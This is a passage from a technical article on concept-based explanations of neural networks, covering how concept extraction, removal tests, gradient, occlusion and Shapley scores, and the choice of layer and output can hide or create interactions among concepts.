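# Interactions among discovered concepts and what additive importance scores miss

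## Concepts, importance scores and joint use

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained neural network does in terms of features that people can name. Older methods for image classifiers produce heatmaps of the pixels that matter for a prediction. Concept-based methods instead break one layer's activation (the numbers the layer computes for an image) into recurring patterns such as "wheel", "window" or "grass".

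Finding a pattern does not show that the network uses it. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "grass", which may help to describe the activations for photographs of St Bernards but have no effect on whether the network labels the dog correctly. Most methods therefore give each concept an importance score, usually a single number. These scores work well enough when concepts act separately, but they are hard to interpret when the network uses several concepts jointly. A car classifier might need a wheel, a window and a bumper together, or any one of them might be enough, and the three scores can look the same in both cases.

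### From an activation to concepts

The usual procedure splits the network in two at a chosen layer. The lower part turns an input x into an activation a, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The upper part, g, maps a to the output, such as the score for the class "car".

Single neurons would be the obvious candidates for concepts, but many of them respond to unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore look for directions: fixed patterns across all the neurons of the layer. An extraction algorithm finds a set of directions d₁, …, d_k and, for each input, a coefficient uᵢ giving the amount of each concept present, so that

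a ≈ u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + u_k d_k.

Fel and colleagues showed that clustering, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization all solve the same problem, dictionary learning, under different constraints. Sparse autoencoders also learn a dictionary of directions, but compute the coefficients with a trained network.

- **Clustering** (K-means, in the method ACE) groups the activations and uses the centre of each group as a direction. Every activation gets exactly one concept, so a wheel and a window cannot both appear in the same activation and there is nothing to combine.
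- **Principal component analysis** (PCA) picks directions at right angles to one another along which the activations vary most. Coefficients can be negative, and a concept present in every image of a class may go unnoticed because it does not vary.
- **Non-negative matrix factorization** (NMF) permits only non-negative coefficients and directions, so concepts can add to an activation but never cancel. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, applied it to random crops of images. For the class "chain saw" they obtained concepts that seem to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.
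- **Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) are small networks trained to rewrite activations using a few features from a large dictionary. In the form that Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, describe, a nonlinear encoder computes the coefficients, and a linear decoder multiplies them by the directions and adds up the results.

The algorithm supplies only the directions and coefficients. People name each direction by looking at the inputs with the highest coefficients and deciding that it means, say, "wheel". The approximation (≈) can also have a large error. In the last layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, Fel and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction error of 0.57 for NMF, 0.54 for PCA and 0.66 for K-means, where 0 would be a perfect reconstruction.

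### Removing concepts

To remove a concept, one sets its coefficient to zero and runs the upper network on what is left. A coalition S is the subset of the concepts under study that is kept when the others are removed, and the response function v(S) is the resulting output. Three concepts have eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and sixteen have 65,536. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) studied the sixteen most active SAE features for each prompt to a language model and measured a sample of 384 coalitions.

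There is more than one way to carry out the removal. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, rebuild the activation from the kept concepts alone. Leaving aside any constant term in the decoder, this is

v(S) = g(sum of uᵢdᵢ over the concepts in S).

Here even the full coalition need not return the network's real output, since whatever the dictionary failed to capture is gone. Ma and colleagues start from the real activation and subtract only the removed concepts:

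v(S) = g(a − sum of uᵢdᵢ over the concepts not in S).

The full coalition now reproduces the original output exactly, and the reconstruction error stays fixed throughout. With errors as large as those for ResNet50, the two procedures could easily give different response functions for the same network and concepts. Ma and colleagues also compute v separately for each prompt, while Zheng and Raskutti average it over inputs, which can hide cases where the network behaves quite differently from one input to another.

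"Absent" can also mean something other than zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scores for input features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list three common choices: replacing a missing feature with a fixed reference value, averaging over replacement values drawn from a reference distribution, or averaging over the values that are likely given the features still present. The two averages agree in general only when the features are statistically independent. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to this choice. CRAFT instead multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, which weakens most concepts without removing them. Its importance score, a total Sobol index, is based on the resulting variation in the output. Any claim that a network uses two concepts jointly is therefore about one particular v, with its layer, output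 and removal rule.

### Additive explanations and four small examples

To give an additive explanation of v is to claim that a constant and one number per concept are enough to reproduce it:

v(S) = c + sum of wᵢ over the concepts in S.

This is a strong claim, because it means that adding the wheel changes the output by the same amount whether or not the window and the bumper are there. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that no such sum can reproduce. People often use additive explanations as approximations, which is reasonable if the interactions are small. But readers can easily mistake a bar chart of importance scores for an additive explanation when nobody has checked whether one fits.

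Four artificial response functions illustrate the possibilities, and three of them use the part concepts wheel, window and bumper. AND gives 1 only if all three are present, OR gives 1 if at least one is present, and SUM adds one third for each one present.

| Concepts kept (S) | AND | OR | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| wheel | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| window | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| bumper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
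| wheel, window | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| wheel, bumper | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| window, bumper | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| wheel, window, bumper | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PARITY has just two concepts, A and B, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is present.

| Concepts kept (S) | PARITY |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A, B | 0 |

Only SUM has an exact additive explanation, with c = 0 and one third per part. In AND, the rows with a single part force each part's score to be 0, so the total misses the 1 in the last row. In OR, the same rows force each score to be 1, so the total for the full coalition would be 3 rather than 1. In PARITY, adding A raises the output when B is absent and lowers it when B is present, so A's effect has no single direction.

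The first table assumes an image in which all three parts are visible. If the image shows no window, the window's coefficient is already zero, and a network that follows AND gives 0 for every coalition. Removing the wheel then does not change the output, even though the network uses wheels. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, calls a feature "gated" when an unmet condition elsewhere switches off its effect in this way.

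### Sums in the activation, interactions in the output

All of the extraction methods above rebuild the activation as a sum of concepts. Ma and colleagues point out that even with a linear decoder, the concepts' effects on the output may not add up, because later layers can make features reinforce or suppress one another.

A toy upper network shows how little it takes. Suppose it begins by computing s, a weighted sum of the activation to which each concept contributes exactly 1 when present, so that s simply counts the concepts. Everything after that uses only the function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, which is a standard ingredient of neural networks:

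- AND = max(0, s − 2)
- OR = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1)
- SUM = s/3
- PARITY = max(0, s) − 2 × max(0, s − 1), with two concepts

The three car functions have the same directions, coefficients and decoder. They differ only in one or two ReLU neurons above the chosen layer, so inspecting the decoder would not reveal the difference.

Ma and colleagues prove that v is exactly additive if the upper network is affine over the activations tested, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant. But v can also be additive when the upper network is not affine, for example when it passes each concept through a separate ReLU.

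Overlap between directions is different from interaction in this sense. Costa and Tolooshams measure how much two directions overlap, weighted by how often and how strongly the two concepts are active together, and they caution that this measure does not by itself imply any benefit or harm to downstream behaviour. In the toy network, AND would still be an interaction even if the three directions were at right angles and so had no overlap.

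### What "used jointly" can mean

The phrase covers at least three situations, and they call for different evidence.

Parts can be complementary, so that together they do more than the sum of what each adds alone, as in AND. They can also be redundant, able to stand in for one another, as in OR. Olah and colleagues reported circuits in InceptionV1 that implement AND, OR and XOR (the logical name for PARITY) over visual features. In the OR-like circuit, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and later neurons respond to either. The two pathways also inhibit each other, so the circuit partly resembles PARITY too.

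Language models show a similar mixture. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted connections between the components of GPT-2 small into AND, OR and ADDER gates (ADDER corresponds to SUM). They removed one or two connections leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did very little. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. These results are partly built in, because Chen and colleagues had sorted the connections by how the output responded to removing and restoring them. Their comparison with an earlier map of the same circuit, which completes a sentence with the right person's name, is more informative. The AND gates typically joined components with different functions, while the OR gates almost exclusively joined components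 with the same function, as one would expect of backups. The comparison covers one task in one small model, and the units are connections rather than concepts.

A concept can have a high importance score and still be dispensable. Zheng and Raskutti test for redundancy by taking the minimum, rather than the average, of what a concept adds to each possible coalition of other concepts. If the minimum is zero, they count the concept as redundant. This assumes that a concept that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger coalition containing it. An AND interaction violates this assumption. The wheel adds nothing until the window and the bumper are both present, so its minimum is zero even though the network cannot do without it.

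In the remaining case, the arrangement of the parts matters. Olah and colleagues describe a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. They also note that the dog-head circuit could have worked by detecting a "jumble" of eyes, fur and snout, but some of its units detect a head joined to a neck only when the head is on the correct side. Holistic dependence is the general term for reliance on several parts being present, or arranged, together.

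A table of v(S) cannot separate these two forms of holistic dependence, because removing concepts changes which parts are present but not where they are. For example, a network might output 1 only when the wheels sit below the window and the bumper between them. On an ordinary photograph of a car, removing any part brings the output to 0, so the table is identical to the one for AND. Telling the two apart requires moving the parts around while keeping them all in the picture.

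Suppose wheel, window and bumper all get the same high score. AND, OR and SUM each treat the three parts alike, so any method that scores interchangeable concepts equally will give the parts equal scores in all three cases. This applies to ConceptSHAP, which averages what a concept adds over all the orders in which the concepts could be added, as well as to simpler scores. Features with similar scores can also play different roles in real data. Across eight real tabular datasets, Oh compared pairs of features with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used additive method. In 45–57% of the pairs, the two features received different labels in a scheme that separates features acting alone from amplified (AND-like), redundant (OR-like) and other kinds. The labels depend on a threshold for what counts as a relevant effect, and input columns are not concepts, so the percentage may not carry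 over to image or language models.

The distinction matters when someone acts on the scores. If the wheel concept disappears from the activation, the output falls from 1 to 0 under AND and to two thirds under SUM, but stays at 1 under OR. If arrangement matters, the output can fall sharply even when every part is visible. Three high scores don't show which of these networks is present, so one has to work out which further measurements would.

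## Choosing the layer and the output to measure

Computing v(S) requires choosing which layer to remove concepts from and which output to measure. Either choice can determine in advance whether concepts appear to be used jointly. Concept-based methods for images usually work on the last layer before the class scores, where concepts cannot interact in their effect on those scores. By contrast, measuring a probability instead of a raw score can create interactions between concepts whose effects inside the network are purely additive.

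### Why the last layer is additive

An image classifier usually ends with a linear step. For each class, it multiplies the activation of the penultimate layer by a list of weights w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The result is the class's logit, a raw score that can be any number. If the upper network consists of this step alone, rebuilding the activation from the concepts in S gives

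v(S) = b + w · (sum of uᵢdᵢ over the concepts in S) = b + sum of cᵢ over the concepts in S,

where cᵢ = uᵢ(w · dᵢ). Each cᵢ depends only on the coefficient and direction of concept i, so the numbers cᵢ form an exact additive explanation. Subtracting the removed concepts from the real activation gives the same cᵢ with a different constant, which now includes the effect of whatever the dictionary failed to capture. A poor reconstruction can thus make the total wrong, but it cannot create an interaction.

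The result also holds for some slightly earlier layers. ResNet50 averages its last feature map over all image positions before the linear step. Averaging is linear, so the result holds whether one extracts concepts before it (as ICE does) or after it (as CRAFT does). The argument fails if the model takes the maximum over positions instead, or if it applies a normalization step just before the final linear layer, as most language models do.

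### Parts that earlier layers have already combined

An additive result at the penultimate layer describes only the last step of the computation. Suppose each picture shows a wheel, a window, both or neither. Below the penultimate layer, a neuron responds to a wheel only if there is a window above it. This gives a concept with coefficient 1 when both parts are visible and 0 otherwise. A second concept has coefficient 1 whenever a window is visible, and the logit is the sum of the two coefficients. People see wheels in all the pictures with the highest coefficients for the first concept, so they name it "wheel".

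There are now two ways to remove the wheel. One is to start from a photograph with both parts and remove concepts at the penultimate layer. The other is to remove the parts from the photograph and rerun the whole network.

| What is left | Logit after removing concepts | Logit after removing parts from the picture |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| wheel | 1 | 0 |
| window | 1 | 1 |
| wheel and window | 2 | 2 |

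In the middle column, the wheel adds 1 with or without the window, while in the right-hand column it adds 1 only with the window. Both columns are correct, but only the right-hand one shows that the network needs a window to count a wheel. The middle column doesn't show this because concept removal starts after that computation has finished.

InceptionV1 combines windows and wheels early. The neuron that responds to windows above wheels is in mixed4c, which Olah and colleagues describe as a mid-late layer, and several more blocks follow before the class scores. In the next layer, the network spreads its car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Concepts extracted near the output may therefore include a single direction for "car" that already merges the wheel and the window.

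To see parts being combined, we therefore need a layer where they are still separate concepts, with at least one nonlinear step above it. An interaction may not appear even at an earlier layer, because the network may in fact just add the parts. In language models, Ma and colleagues usually found larger departures from additivity at earlier layers than at later ones.

### The case for the last layer

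There is nevertheless evidence for using the last layer. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet50, using PCA, K-means and NMF on ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. They measured reconstruction error, the sparsity of the coefficients and the stability of the concepts across subsets of the data, and used two further metrics to compare the reconstructed activations with real ones. Overall, the last block tended to score best.

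They then scored the concepts with eight importance methods and tested the scores in three ways:

- Concept deletion removes the concepts one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each removal. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly.
- Concept insertion starts with no concepts and adds them in order of importance. A good ranking makes the output rise quickly.
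- Concept fidelity removes random sets of a fixed size and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

All three tests gave better results towards the end of the network. Fel and colleagues also proved that four methods are optimal on all three tests for the penultimate layer. Gradient Input multiplies each coefficient by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Integrated Gradients averages that gradient along a path from zero to the actual coefficients before multiplying. Occlusion measures the drop in output when one concept is removed. RISE averages the output over random masks that weaken the other concepts while keeping the one in question.

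The proof uses the numbers cᵢ from the derivation above. When the output is b plus the sum of the cᵢ, the gradient is the same everywhere, so Gradient Input and Integrated Gradients both give cᵢ. (Fel and colleagues' formula for Integrated Gradients has an extra factor of one half, which looks like a mistake and does not affect the theorems.) Removing concept i lowers the output by cᵢ, which is the Occlusion score. RISE gives cᵢ/2 plus the same constant for every concept.

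For fidelity, removing a set of concepts lowers the output by the sum of their cᵢ. The sum of their scores equals this drop up to a positive factor and a constant, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1. For deletion, removing the n concepts with the largest cᵢ gives the lowest output after n removals. The best set of n + 1 contains the best set of n, so a single ranking is optimal at every step. Insertion works the same way in reverse. Fel and colleagues prove this part with matroids, structures for which picking the best remaining item at each step gives the best total.

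The plain gradient, which the widely used TCAV score is based on, fails because it reduces to w · dᵢ, which does not depend on how much of the concept is present. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies, also fails because the gradient is constant, so every concept gets a score of zero.

Fel and colleagues stress that the result is "only true for the concepts in the penultimate layer". At earlier layers there may be no fixed cᵢ to recover. Suppose concepts A and B together add 1 to the output, but neither adds anything without the other, while C always adds 0.4. The best single concept to insert is C, but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking is optimal at both steps. Fidelity, the correlation between predicted and actual drops in the output, can also be as low as −1. Starting from all three concepts, Occlusion gives A and B a score of 1 each and C a score of 0.4. Summing these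 scores predicts a drop of 2 from removing A and B, and 1.4 from removing either pair that includes C. The actual drops are 1 and 1.4, so the correlation across the three pairs is −1.

This affects how to read the better test results near the output. Concept fidelity is higher when effects are additive, because it compares the effect of removing a set of concepts with the sum of their single scores. Deletion and insertion also give better results at layers where one ranking works for every set size. The last layer therefore gives reliable single scores partly because it leaves so little opportunity for joint effects. The extraction metrics don't have this problem, and they can show a real disadvantage of earlier layers, where the concepts may reconstruct the activations less well or change more from one sample of images to another.

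### A linear surrogate and what it can measure

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test explanations at the last layer using a surrogate, a formula that estimates the network's output from the explanation. They measure how far the estimate is from the actual output. They object to deletion tests partly because removing a concept can leave an activation unlike any that the network normally produces.

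For each class, their surrogate, SURF, adds up the concept coefficients, each weighted by that concept's importance score for the class. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be this simple because it stands for the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If it takes a complicated function to connect the two, the person still does not know how the network reached its output. They also require that the surrogate use the importance scores and that the error cover all classes.

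Two earlier surrogates do not meet these requirements. The ICE surrogate rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the network's own final layer. The ConceptSHAP surrogate first trains a small neural network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the activation. Neither uses the importance scores, so the scores could be wrong without affecting the result.

Kumar and Ahuja checked this by making explanations progressively more random. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, which had 101 classes in their setup. The perfect explanation had one concept per class, with the direction of the class's weight vector as the concept's direction and the vector's length as its importance. They first replaced the importance scores with random numbers, then randomized the directions as well. The table gives the error in the predicted probabilities, which is half the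 sum of the absolute differences over all classes. It is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance scores | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random scores and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's error increased at each step. ICE's surrogate gave a perfect result with random importance scores, and the trained surrogate did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. The check also shows that looking only at the top class can hide large errors. With random importance scores, SURF still picked the same class as the network for 97.5% of images, even though its probability error was 0.862.

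Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per output. According to their supplement, the SAE had 505 features, of which five could be active at once. "Same top class" is the share of images for which the surrogate's top class matched the network's.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Probability error | Mean logit error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
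| SAE | sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | subspaces, from image segments | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | subspaces | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | NMF | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | NMF | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | directions trained to preserve accuracy | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | singular value decomposition | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |

The SAE also had the lowest probability error on two other image classifiers, but that error ranged from 0.226 on InceptionV3 to 0.567 on VGG11. In predicting face attributes, MCD had a lower error than the SAE. As the number of concepts grew, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two error measures.

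The step from the last layer to the logits is linear, so a weighted sum of suitable concepts could reproduce it exactly. These errors are therefore not evidence that the model uses concepts jointly. They must come from information that the concepts leave out, from the way a method computes its coefficients, or from the importance scores. Kumar and Ahuja point out that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, and these concepts may describe other images badly.

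The units of the scores probably matter too. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set each importance to the concept direction's weight in the logit. For CRAFT, they used its Sobol scores, which are shares of variance and never negative. Multiplying coefficients by shares of variance usually won't give logits of the right size or sign, even if the concepts are good and their ranking is sensible. CRAFT's error of 0.878 is therefore fair evidence that its bar chart is not an additive explanation of the logit, but weaker evidence that its concepts are poor.

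At an intermediate layer where the network computes AND, SURF's weighted sum would have an error even if the explanation correctly stated that the output needs a wheel, a window and a bumper together, because SURF has no term for joint effects. Kumar and Ahuja say that SURF does not apply to intermediate layers, because the relationship between the explanation and the output is nonlinear there. Adding a term for each pair of five concepts would mean ten more numbers per class, which is harder to follow than five numbers but still much simpler than a trained network. Kumar and Ahuja's argument for simplicity supports using as few terms as the network's behaviour allows, which at some layers will be more than one per concept.

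### Logits and probabilities

The choice of output matters even when the layer stays the same. Take three concepts, with a, b and c equal to 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the logit be

z = −4 + 2a + 2b + 2c.

For a yes-or-no output, the sigmoid function turns the logit z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

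| Concepts present | Logit z | Probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.881 |

The interaction of a and b is the effect of adding both minus the effects of adding each alone. In the logit it is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, with or without c. In the probability it depends on the starting point on the curve, even though a and b stay the same. When c is absent, adding either concept raises p by about 0.10 and adding both raises it by 0.48, so the interaction is about 0.28 and a and b look complementary. When c is present, adding either raises p by 0.381 and adding both raises it by twice as much, so the interaction is 0. If a fourth concept with the same weight were present along with c, the interaction would be about −0.28, and a and b would look redundant.

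Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which uses the same function to turn a weighted sum into a probability. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that two variables can interact in the probability even when the model's interaction coefficient is zero. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, give an example with friendship data. Having a friendship returned and having friends in common reinforced each other when people formed ties, but partly substituted for each other when people maintained them. The model's coefficients did not show this contrast. Functions other than the sigmoid can have such effects too. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) uses the example of a product of two variables, whose interaction disappears when you take the logarithm.

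Reading only the predicted label is even more drastic. Suppose the network predicts "car" whenever the logit z is above zero. With z = −5 + 2a + 2b + 2c, it predicts "car" only if all three concepts are present, as in AND. With −1 in place of −5, any one of them is enough, as in OR. Each concept adds 2 to the logit in both cases, so accuracy after removing concepts is a poor way to find out whether the network combines them before the final threshold.

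The probability is still a valid output to measure. If a system acts when p reaches 0.5, it matters that a and b reach that threshold together but not alone. But this concerns the consequences of the score, and it would be true of any classifier that adds up evidence. An interaction in the logit gives more specific information about what the upper network computes.

Logits have their own weakness when there are several classes, because the softmax function uses all the logits to compute each class's probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, note that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If "wheel" raised every class's logit by 2, it would have a substantial score for the car logit but no effect on the probability of "car". A concept that has no effect on the car logit can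 also lower the probability of "car" by raising the logit for "truck".

The difference between two logits, such as car minus truck, avoids both problems for that comparison. Any amount added to both logits cancels, and the difference is still additive if the upper network is linear. The difference also equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. Lerma and Lucas also suggest using the logarithm of a single class's probability. This removes the shared amount too, but it depends nonlinearly on all the other logits, so it can show interactions even at the penultimate layer.

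Researchers disagree about which output to use by default. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, because the training loss depends on them. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when a probability is close to 0 or 1. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports almost the reverse, with Grad-CAM and its relatives doing better on probabilities and methods based on integrated gradients doing better on logits. It also criticizes attribution methods for often leaving it unclear which output they explain. Given this disagreement, choosing the output to suit the question is safer than choosing it to suit the scoring method.

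### Rules for choosing and reporting

- To find out whether the network combines parts, use a layer where the parts appear as separate concepts and where at least one nonlinear step remains above. If possible, test several layers, and report how well the concepts reconstruct the activations at each.
- Do not report the absence of interactions between the penultimate layer and a logit as a finding. Use it to test the code, which should return zero up to rounding error. Ma and colleagues ran controls with affine upper networks and obtained this result.
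- Use a logit, or the difference between two named logits, to study how the upper network combines concepts. Use a probability or a label to study the effect on a decision.
- If an interaction appears in the probability, compute it in the logit for the same coalitions. If it vanishes there, attribute it to the conversion into probabilities.
- State the exact layer and every operation between it and the output, including pooling and normalization. Give the output for the empty and full coalitions as well, since they show which part of the probability curve the test covered.
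- Say whether the test removed concepts from an activation or parts from an image. Only the second can reveal combinations that the network formed below the chosen layer.

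## Gradient, removal and Shapley scores for single concepts

At the penultimate layer, several scoring methods agree because each concept adds a fixed amount to the logit. At earlier layers, part of the output may depend on several concepts together, and methods that give one number per concept differ in how they assign that part. Gradient and removal scores credit every concept in an AND with the whole effect and every concept in an OR with none of it. Shapley values split the effect equally in both cases.

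### Gradients along a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, the gradient score that ACE later adopted. The user picks a concept such as "striped" and supplies example images of it, along with some random images. A linear classifier learns to tell the activations of the two sets apart, and the direction at right angles to its boundary serves as the concept's direction, d. For an input with activation a, the sensitivity of a class is the slope of its logit h in that direction:

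S(x) = ∇h(a) · d.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this slope is positive.

In the toy ReLU networks for AND, OR and SUM, the concept directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. On a photograph that shows all three parts, the slope along each part's direction is 1 for AND, 1/3 for SUM and 0 for OR. If every car photograph shows all three, each part's TCAV score is 0 for OR and 1 for both AND and SUM, because TCAV counts only the sign of the slope. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the slopes instead, which would give 1 for AND and 1/3 for SUM.

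A TCAV score of 0 usually means that more of the concept would lower the logit in every image, but under OR the score is 0 because more of the concept would make no difference. A zero slope also doesn't prove that a concept is redundant. Suppose the output depends on a single concept with coefficient u and equals 2u up to a maximum of 1. At u = 1 the slope is zero, but removing the concept lowers the output from 1 to 0.

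PARITY causes a different problem, which involves the test for meaningless directions. Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard a direction if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. PARITY can be written as a + b − 2ab, where a and b are the amounts of A and B, so the slope for A is 1 − 2b. If half the images with an output of 1 show only A, with a slope of 1, and half show only B, with a slope of −1, the TCAV score for A is exactly 0.5. The test would then discard A, even though the output depends on it completely. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that TCAV might miss concepts related by XOR for this reason.

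### From removal to Shapley values

The removal score, or Occlusion, is the drop in output when one concept disappears from the full set N:

rᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

Under AND, each part scores 1, so the scores sum to 3 for an output of 1. Under OR, each part scores 0, although removing all three together would reduce the output to 0. The scores add up to the output only under SUM, where each part scores one third.

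Removal measures what a concept adds when all the others are already present. We can also measure what it adds when no others are present, v({i}) − v(∅), or when only some are. The Shapley value averages the concept's contribution over all the orders in which the concepts can be added. Three parts have six possible orders, and the wheel comes first in two, second in two and last in two.

| Response function | Added first | Added second | Added last (removal score) | Average (Shapley value) |
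|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| SUM | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In PARITY, A adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, and so is B's.

For n concepts, the general formula is

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before i.

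Another way to compare the scores is to write each response function as a sum of products. Let a, b and c equal 1 when the wheel, window and bumper are present, and 0 otherwise:

- AND = abc
- OR = a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc
- SUM = (a + b + c)/3

Every response function has exactly one formula of this kind. Adding a concept to the empty set changes the response by the coefficient of the term that contains only that concept. Removing it from the full set lowers the response by the sum of the coefficients of all terms that contain it, so the formula abc gives each of its three concepts a removal score of 1. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the concepts in its term, then sums each concept's shares. For the wheel under OR, this gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3.

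A Shapley value includes the effects of interactions between concepts, but the value alone doesn't show how much of it came from them. Shapley-based interaction indices assign separate scores to pairs or larger groups of concepts.

### How the starting point reverses the sign

People often compare the loss from removing two concepts together with the sum of the losses from removing each alone. This can make the concepts look redundant when both are required. Under AND, the output is 1 only if the wheel and the window are both present, so removing either one or both lowers it by 1. The joint loss is therefore 1, while the separate losses sum to 2, because either removal alone already reduces the output to 0.

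| | Loss from removing one, two or all three | Gain from adding one, two or all three |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| SUM | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 |

Starting from nothing, the AND parts are complementary because none of them adds anything alone, but together they add 1. Under OR, the gains are subadditive. The losses are superadditive because removing any one part leaves the output unchanged, but removing all three reduces it to 0.

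For two concepts, the reversal is exact. The interaction measured from nothing is

I = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

The joint loss minus the two separate losses is

[v(A, B) − v(∅)] − [v(A, B) − v(B)] − [v(A, B) − v(A)] = −I.

The minus sign comes from counting a loss as a positive number. If the change in output is recorded instead, so that a drop from 1 to 0 counts as −1, the same calculation gives +I. With more than two concepts, the interaction between two of them also depends on whether the others are present. In the three-part AND, the interaction between wheel and window is 1 if the bumper is present and 0 if it is absent. In the three-part OR, it is 0 with the bumper and −1 without it.

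*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in language models. Activation patching replaces some of one prompt's activations with those from another. "Noising" starts from a prompt that the model completes correctly and inserts activations from an altered prompt, much like removing concepts from the full set. "Denoising" starts from the altered prompt and restores the original activations. If a component needs both A and B, noising either one changes the output, but denoising only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, the results are reversed.

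Chen and colleagues use this contrast to sort the connections in a language model. They search for important connections once by noising and once by denoising. They assign connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found both ways to ADDER gates. The two searches need matching thresholds, or some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies the same sorting rule.

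Using both starting points can still miss a joint effect. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of the three parts are present. Adding one part to nothing has no effect, and neither does removing one part from the full set. Each part changes the output only when it is added second, so its Shapley value is again one third.

Redundancy in real models is also less clear-cut than in an OR function. Some attention heads in language models take over when another head is removed, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that this backup is usually incomplete. In one study they cite, it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the head still revealed about 30%. A concept can therefore have a small removal score even if it normally contributes a lot to the output.

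### ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP, by Yeh and colleagues, applies the Shapley formula to a different quantity from v(S). It measures how well one could recover the correct labels from a set of concepts, in four steps:

1. For each patch of an image, or each short stretch of a text, compute how closely the activation matches each concept direction, set small values to zero and normalize the rest.
2. Train a small network, with two layers and 500 hidden units, to turn these values back into a full activation.
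3. Pass that activation through the rest of the original network and measure the accuracy of its predictions.
4. Compare this accuracy with the original network's accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both.

The result is the completeness score of a set of concepts S:

η(S) = (accuracy from S − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy).

A completeness score of 1 means the concepts are enough to match the network's original accuracy. In a test on film reviews, the network had an accuracy of 0.9 and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the concepts recovered about 0.89.

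ConceptSHAP then puts η in place of v in the Shapley formula. Four axioms determine the result:

- **Efficiency:** the scores of all the concepts sum to the completeness of the full set.
- **Symmetry:** two concepts that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a concept that adds nothing to any subset gets 0.
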